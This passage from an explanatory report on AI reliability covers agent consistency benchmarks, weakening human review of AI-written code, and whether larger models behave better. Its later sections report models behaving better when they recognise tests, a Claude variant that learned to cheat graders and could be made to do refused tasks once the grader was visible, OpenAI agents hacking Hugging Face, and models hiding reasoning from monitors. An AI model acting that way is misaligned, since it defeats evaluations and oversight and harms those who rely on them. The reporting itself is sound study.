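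Safety, which the paper defines narrowly as limited damage, did improve. The most capable model from each company broke the rules least often, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer than smaller ones, but often less consistent. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task, so its runs vary more. Part of the pattern may also come from the measure, which treats a task the model always fails as perfectly consistent. A model that goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time becomes more capable but scores as less consistent. The loss of consistency still matters to users, as in the refund claims example.

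Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current models are far from perfect accuracy and that developers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. The time horizon results suggest that greater capability improves reliability on some tasks but not others. As a model's horizon grows, the short tasks at which it once succeeded half of the time become fairly safe to delegate, but it remains unreliable on the longest tasks it can do at all.

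The study covers only two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and AI models judged the safety violations. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness in the models where they could, so the agents may be even less consistent in ordinary use.

### Software that AI writes

Programming offers evidence from actual use. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that makes customer support software. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests (proposed changes that are accepted into a program) per engineer within a year.

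The company came close to its goal in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of the changes. The researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and doubled only after roughly nine months of use. Most of the gain was in newer code, with almost none in old code. Because conditions at the company were unusually favorable, with no limits on use of the tools, He and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound for the industry.

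The number of merged pull requests measures only quantity. The added changes were larger and included proportionally more new features, but Wirth would not have counted extra features as an improvement. The study's two measures of quality, the share of changes that developers later reverted and the rate of fixes after merging, both stayed flat. AI therefore didn't make the average change noticeably worse, but if developers produce twice as many changes and revert the same share, they have twice as many to undo.

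Counts of reverts and fixes also include only the defects that somebody notices. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, automated review soon covered more changes than human review did, and the people who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. A flat revert rate is less reassuring if fewer people are looking closely. Defects that make code hard to maintain may take years to show up, and results from other studies are mixed. He and colleagues cite work that found more technical debt (shortcuts that make later changes harder) in AI-written code, and a controlled experiment in which developers had no more difficulty when they later worked on such code.

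Open-source projects show a similar, though less uniform, decline in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and that share has barely moved since early 2024. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

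*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written by people with AI help without any explicit review. About two thirds of these came from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing. Projects usually review outsiders' changes more slowly and carefully than those of core members, but here they approved them faster and with less scrutiny. Review rates indicate how likely people are to catch a bad change before it causes trouble, though they don't measure code quality. This safeguard is weakening while AI writes more of the code.

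### Whether larger models behave better

A dependable model also has to act as its users and developers intend, which skill alone doesn't guarantee. Anthropic scores each model with automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower is better. IT之家 reports that the scores Kaplan cites fall as the pretrained model gets larger. Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67.

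The trend agrees with Rabanser and colleagues' finding that larger models break fewer rules, but it is weak evidence that scale itself improves behavior, because it rests on four models from one company that may also differ in their later training. The total decline is about 16%, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how much less misbehavior that means in practice.

Kaplan adds that newer models are more aware of being tested, which complicates the comparison. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes half of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 1%. If its successor recognizes three quarters of the tests, the measured rate will be 0.5%, although the successor behaves no better in use.

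Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, behaved better when it suspected a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed this suspicion about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterward. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to the suspicion, misaligned behavior increased in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as its predecessors, so test awareness explained only part of the improvement. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's Pachocki expects models to become even more aware of evaluation and current methods of checking alignment to get worse.

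Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. Some of the automatically graded tasks in reinforcement learning are faulty or impossible, so a model can earn a high score on them only by cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst such tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat and hack on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary version and refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused.

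This experiment bears on whether more capable models are more dependable because RL has produced much of the recent gain in capability. More RL teaches a model to do the work only if the tasks are sound. Otherwise it teaches the model to satisfy the grader, and a more capable model will be better at that too. IT之家 reports that Kaplan raised the same concern about limiting only pretraining, which could push developers toward more RL in flawed training environments.

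Severe failures still occur in the most advanced systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning work while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). One incident is little evidence of how often such failures happen.

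Monitoring may become harder as models improve. Kaplan acknowledges that a more capable pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out where a monitor could read it. He also acknowledges that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control what it writes in its reasoning better than earlier models could. He still expects developers to be able to track specific kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a test environment or tampering with an evaluation, if they improve the monitoring models along with the models they monitor.
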